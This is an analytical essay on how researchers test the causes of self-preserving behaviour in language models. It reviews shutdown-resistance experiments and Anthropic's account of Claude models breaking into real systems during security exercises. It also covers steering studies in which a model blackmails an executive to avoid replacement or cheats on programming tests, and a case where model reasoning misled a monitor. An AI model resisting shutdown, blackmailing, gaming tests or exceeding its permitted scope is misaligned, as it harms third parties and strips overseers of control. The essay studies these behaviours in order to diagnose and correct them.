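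Only the planner in the top row fits the usual argument for instrumental convergence, in which the agent stays on as a means to something else. A planner that valued staying on for its own sake would, like the agent with the habit, delete the script even if another agent were ready to take over. Researchers could tell these two apart by testing an unfamiliar form of shutdown, because only the planner would look for a way around it.

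Real networks may combine these mechanisms. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that what current models learned from imitating text still substantially influences them after further training, so a model may plan in one situation and follow a familiar script in another. It may also get its goal from its instructions and then plan how to achieve it. One trial in each column would therefore prove little, and an experimenter would need many versions of each setting, with different wordings and tasks.

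The four mechanisms also need different remedies. If the network misread its instructions, a clearer rule may be enough. If the behavior is a habit, the agent needs training episodes that reward it for allowing interruptions, and if it is imitation, different training text might help. None of these is sure to work if the agent is planning, because it may follow the new rule in the cases the rule covers and look for another way to finish the batch in other cases.

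## Testing what produces self-preserving behavior in language models

An agent that deletes a shutdown script may be planning, following a habit, imitating human text or giving one instruction priority over another. Researchers can separate these causes much as they separated the effects of grease and time on dustbathing in chicks. With a language model, unlike a chick, an experimenter can also rerun the same moment a thousand times and change a single sentence or a single pattern of internal activity. As with animals, researchers should change one possible cause at a time, measure unrelated acts for comparison and repeat the test in different settings. Testing a language model involves three further steps.

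1. Describe the act without a word for its motive. "The model kept working after a warning that its next command would shut it down" leaves the cause open, while "the model tried to survive" does not. The description should also fix what counts, since saving one's results before a shutdown is different from preventing it.
2. List the rival causes, and for each one find a change that should affect the act if that cause is responsible.
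3. Where possible, raise or lower the internal activity that accompanies the act, and see whether the act becomes more or less common.

### Models that blocked a shutdown

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave models simple math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down. Some interfered with the shutdown and finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs.

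Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still blocked the shutdown in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once they had the instruction, and three other models never blocked the shutdown, with or without the instruction.

Some readers suggested that the models had received conflicting instructions, since they could not both solve all the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade tested this by writing clearer prompts. The models then blocked the shutdown less often, but codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still did so in 47 percent of runs despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task." OpenAI trains its models to prioritize a developer's instructions, which go in a "system prompt", over a user's. Moving the instruction to the system prompt should therefore have made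 the models more likely to follow it, but they blocked the shutdown more often, which Palisade could not explain.

Palisade also looked for signs that the models preferred to stay on. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" lowered the rate in o3 but not in the other models. Adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, raised the rate substantially in every model tested. This is some evidence that the threat to the model itself matters, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognized the warning as fiction. If so, they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

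The models' own explanations are of limited help. The models often said they had blocked the shutdown to finish the task, which may be true. But in some runs they said they had been following instructions to override it, when they had been instructed not to.

A commenter on the post proposed another cause. Developers train these models by automatically scoring their answers to problems, so the models may behave as though someone will score them at the end of every task. The commenter therefore rewrote the prompt so that, once a warning had arrived, a model would earn points for the shutdown and none for further answers. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini blocked the shutdown in 0 of 100 runs each and codex-mini in 1 of 100. Adding a line like the one about never running again barely changed these figures, and no model went above 2 in 100. However, the commenter had also cleared up other confusing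 parts of the prompt, so the points may not have made the difference.

Palisade later published a larger study of thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, blocked the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs without instructions about it. A user instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task reduced its rate to 67 percent, and telling it that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2 percent.

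### Unclear instructions as the cause

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the conflict between instructions more directly in 2025. They built a similar environment where the model had to request math problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the model's next request would shut the machine down. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted how often it made that request immediately.

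| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew about the shutdown | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing before the warning arrived | 7% |
| It might get a warning and must comply | 84% |
| Compliance takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The request to shut down comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request as a failure to comply. The 93 percent of runs in the first row that Gemini failed therefore include some in which it didn't block the shutdown, since it often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Palisade counted only runs in which a model got around the shutdown, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

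The model's written reasoning fits a conflict. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning in the second row, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. Its reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures in the first row and 89 percent of those in the second.

The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 runs. That doesn't show that the true rate of failure is zero. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

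(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. In this environment and with this wording, we can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent with 1,000 runs, and below 0.6 percent with 500.

The last row of the table is the most informative about the cause. A model that valued running for its own sake should have avoided the shutdown even after finishing its task, but none of the three models did. So whatever led them to avoid the shutdown earlier was probably connected to the unfinished task. The result in the fourth row seems to conflict with Palisade's finding that a threat to the model's existence made it block the shutdown more often. But Palisade's prompt left more doubt about which instruction took priority, and perhaps such a threat has an effect only when that is unclear.

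The clarified prompt both gave the shutdown priority and told the model how to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had added the directions on how to comply after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. In their own environment, Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than the ones they had written. Some of the remaining failures may therefore have come from confusion about how to comply rather than about which instruction took priority.

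A member of Palisade replied that the two groups largely agreed. Palisade had never claimed that the models had a general motive to survive, and it also thought that "something like a task-completion drive" explained most of the behavior. The groups still disagreed about how far clear instructions solve the problem, because Palisade's strongest wording had not eliminated the behavior in every model. The Palisade member added that researchers can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior if they search long enough, so finding one is weak evidence of why the behavior occurred. The same is true of prompts that produce a behavior, but Palisade had found the prompt that produced this behavior on about its second attempt.

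"Task-completion drive" has the same weakness as "incubation drive" if it only means that models tend to complete tasks. It becomes informative when it predicts something new. For example, it correctly predicted that models would accept a shutdown once the task was over.

Another critic argued that the reanalysis was not evidence against instrumental convergence. A model might work out that staying on would help it finish its task, but still comply because it gives more weight to a clear instruction. One of the reanalysts answered by distinguishing two versions of the idea. In the narrow version, a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. In the general version, training has made the model preserve itself whatever it is doing. The experiment gave evidence only for the narrow version. The critic replied that the narrow version is enough for instrumental convergence,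 since a model could work out in each new task that staying on is useful.

The critic seems right about what the thesis requires, but neither set of experiments shows that the models worked anything out. A habit of finishing problems would also lead a model to block a shutdown before the last problem and accept it afterward. Telling the model that another machine will solve the remaining problems would help distinguish the habit from planning, as with the deleted script.

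### Follow-up experiments

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers training in AI safety, repeated part of both studies with o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model blocked the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had found a rate of 23 percent in a larger sample, but the difference could be due to chance. With prompts modeled on DeepMind's, the model blocked the shutdown in none of 100 runs.

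Thorstad gives four reasons not to treat Palisade's results as evidence of a catastrophic risk. The models were doing math problems, so nothing serious was at stake. The results come from a single study of a single task. Only one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, kept blocking the shutdown at a high rate after a plain instruction. Clearer instructions can reduce the behavior further. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because o4-mini also sometimes ignored the same kind of instruction when it came in the system prompt.

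In 2026 Palisade Research moved the experiment to a robot. Its *Technical Report* describes a language model controlling a robot dog that had to patrol a room with a red button that would shut the dog down. After seeing a person press the button, the model took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show whether the two rates differ. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made the behavior less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

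The robot experiment shows that the behavior also occurs outside math problems on a computer. We learn less from it about the cause, because the model again had an unfinished task and the shutdown again interfered with it. To separate a preference for staying on from a tendency to finish tasks, an experimenter would need a setting where the two predict different behavior, such as shutting down a robot that has already completed its patrol.

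### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows how easily the first explanation of a behavior can be wrong. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' computer systems during security tests, and it later found a fourth. Each model had to find secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

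None of the models was protecting itself, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise. But like the models in Palisade's experiments, they continued with a task despite good reasons to stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and an internal research model broke into machines near its target on the network. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a faulty command prevented it from doing so, and it then entered another party's system.

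In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as simulated. By September, the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

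The new evidence came mostly from replaying the incidents. Researchers took the record up to a chosen point, edited something the model had seen or written, and ran the model from there many times. The table compares how often the models continued the self-preserving behavior with and without each change.

| Model | What the researchers added | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
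| Claude Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
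| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 86% | 0% |

(The 86 percent in the last row is for replays with a neutral statement in the same place.)

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in 88 percent of replays at that point in the record, up from about 11 percent. If its belief in the simulation had allowed it to continue, doubting the simulation should have made it stop more often. The second row shows that whether the target was real still mattered somewhat. Mythos 5 gave up the original route once the target was clearly real, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

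Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems, while the model had clearly described only about 1 percent that way during the incident. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something about its situation during the incident changed how it interpreted the outputs.

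Opus 4.7 had a different reason for continuing. It wrote openly that the company was real, so evidence of this did not change what it did. When researchers interrupted the replay to ask whether it was authorized to enter the system, it said yes three times out of four, and notices about permission had a large effect on its behavior. The attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 look alike from outside but are affected by different changes, so "attacked a real system during a test" is another functional category.

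A further experiment identified a cause that none of the models had mentioned. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped in 90 percent of replays. It stopped in 55 percent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 percent after three turns. Without the reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. A model's own recent activity seems to weaken an instruction to stop, much as having corrected the spelling in 12 files might make an agent more likely to correct a thirteenth.

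Another cause was that the models had no way to quit. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic summarized its findings as two forms of misalignment, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, so calling Mythos 5 reckless doesn't explain why it kept going. "Biased reasoning" explains a little more, because it means that the model's reading of the evidence shifted toward whatever would justify continuing, and the comparison with separate copies supports this. The experiments on reminders and permission explain the behavior better than either label does, because they identify things that an experimenter can change.

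How the behavior develops is still mostly an open question. Anthropic searched its training records but did not find a single root cause. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it. In a separate test, adding more training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

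### Changing the model's internal activity

In the replays, researchers changed what the models read or wrote and left the internal activity to follow. Other work at Anthropic has changed the activity itself. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed them. If **a**ₑ is the average activity for stories about emotion *e*, and **ā** is the average across all the emotions, the pattern for that emotion is roughly

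**v**ₑ = **a**ₑ − **ā**

after removing patterns that also vary in text without emotion. Each pattern is a list of numbers, or vector. To "steer" the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activity while it is working. Adding the vector for "blissful" when the model read about a task, for example, made it more likely to choose that task over others. This doesn't show that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out.

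In the most relevant experiment, the model handles email at a fictional company. The emails show that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose sharply as the model noted how little time it had and decided on blackmail. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

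The two vectors had the same effects in a quite different setting. Researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, although it could pass the tests with a program that did not solve the problem. Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat this way more often, and steering toward "calm" made it do so less often.

One internal cause therefore affected both blackmail and cheating. Only the blackmail served to keep the model running, so these experiments don't show that several self-preserving acts share a cause. They suggest a causal category that includes behaviors with different functions, just as testosterone affects both fighting and copulation in roosters. "Self-preservation mechanism" would be a poor name for this internal activity, because it also leads a model to cheat on a programming test.

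"Desperation drive" would also be misleading, because it suggests a lasting state like hunger. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. When the model writes a story, for example, they track the character's emotions. The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that tracked the model's own emotional state, although the model can use information from earlier parts of the text.

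Several kinds of internal activity can evidently change how often the model blackmails someone. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. The evidence that raising "desperate" activity is enough to make blackmail more common is stronger than the evidence that blackmail depends on that activity. Showing that dependence would require suppressing the activity in runs where the model would otherwise have blackmailed someone.

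The same vectors would be worth testing in Palisade's experiments and in a related case. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found that models sometimes act to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Keeping another model running could have the same internal cause as self-preservation, even though it is a different behavior. If steering changed blackmail and the protection of other models but did not affect whether a model blocks a shutdown during a math task, the useful causal category would again differ from the one "self-preservation" suggests.

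### Behavioral tests and internal tests

Researchers disagree about which kind of test to trust more. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either kind can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed.

They object to behavioral measures because the same behavior fits many goals. One such measure rates how directed a mouse is toward cheese by how well we can predict its movements if we assume it is trying to reach the cheese. But the mouse might want any food, or only this piece of cheese, or to stop another mouse from getting it. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for reaching it, so we can't distinguish searching for cheese from wandering. Similarly, the goals "finish the problems" and "finish the problems unless a clear instruction says otherwise" both fit what o3 did when it had no instruction about shutdown.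 We can separate them only by testing a new condition, and there will always be finer distinctions left to test.

Internal measures have a different problem, because systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. Part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that reliably finds cheese might only represent something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

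This experiment seems too weak to support a general conclusion. Reordering a network's units changes the list of its weights without changing what it does, so a goal is hard to find in the raw weights. Sofroniew and colleagues looked at activity instead, and tested their findings by changing that activity. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger case that no measurement will reveal a system's one true goal. But researchers can find out that a clear instruction stops o3 from blocking a shutdown, or that a notice about permission stops most of Opus 4.7's attacks, without determining either model's ultimate goal.

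Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue for studying behavior, as long as researchers look beyond success or failure. Two agents can get the same score with different strategies. One coding agent might fix a bug while another hard-codes the answers the tests expect, and both would pass. Cherep and colleagues recommend examining the whole sequence of actions and changing the environment in ways that should affect one strategy and not another. They regard work on a model's internals as complementary, because it can explain how a pattern arises once behavioral tests have found it. However, they warn that internal findings are hard to turn into descriptions that hold across many environments.

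The record so far mostly supports them. Changes to prompts and transcripts produced the clearest findings about both the blocked shutdowns and the security incidents. Anthropic also used interpretability tools on the incidents, and one of them suggested that Mythos 5 sometimes represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated. The tool indicated this in 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation. The tool describes internal activity in ordinary language, and its descriptions can include fabrications, so Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence.

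Internal tests are most valuable when a model's text doesn't reveal the cause of its behavior. Some of the cheating that followed steering toward "desperate" came with calm, methodical reasoning that would have given a reader no hint of the cause. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at risk.

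Behavioral tests also cover only the situations that somebody thinks to build. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It later built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic was therefore cautious about using the results to predict what the models would do on the real internet.
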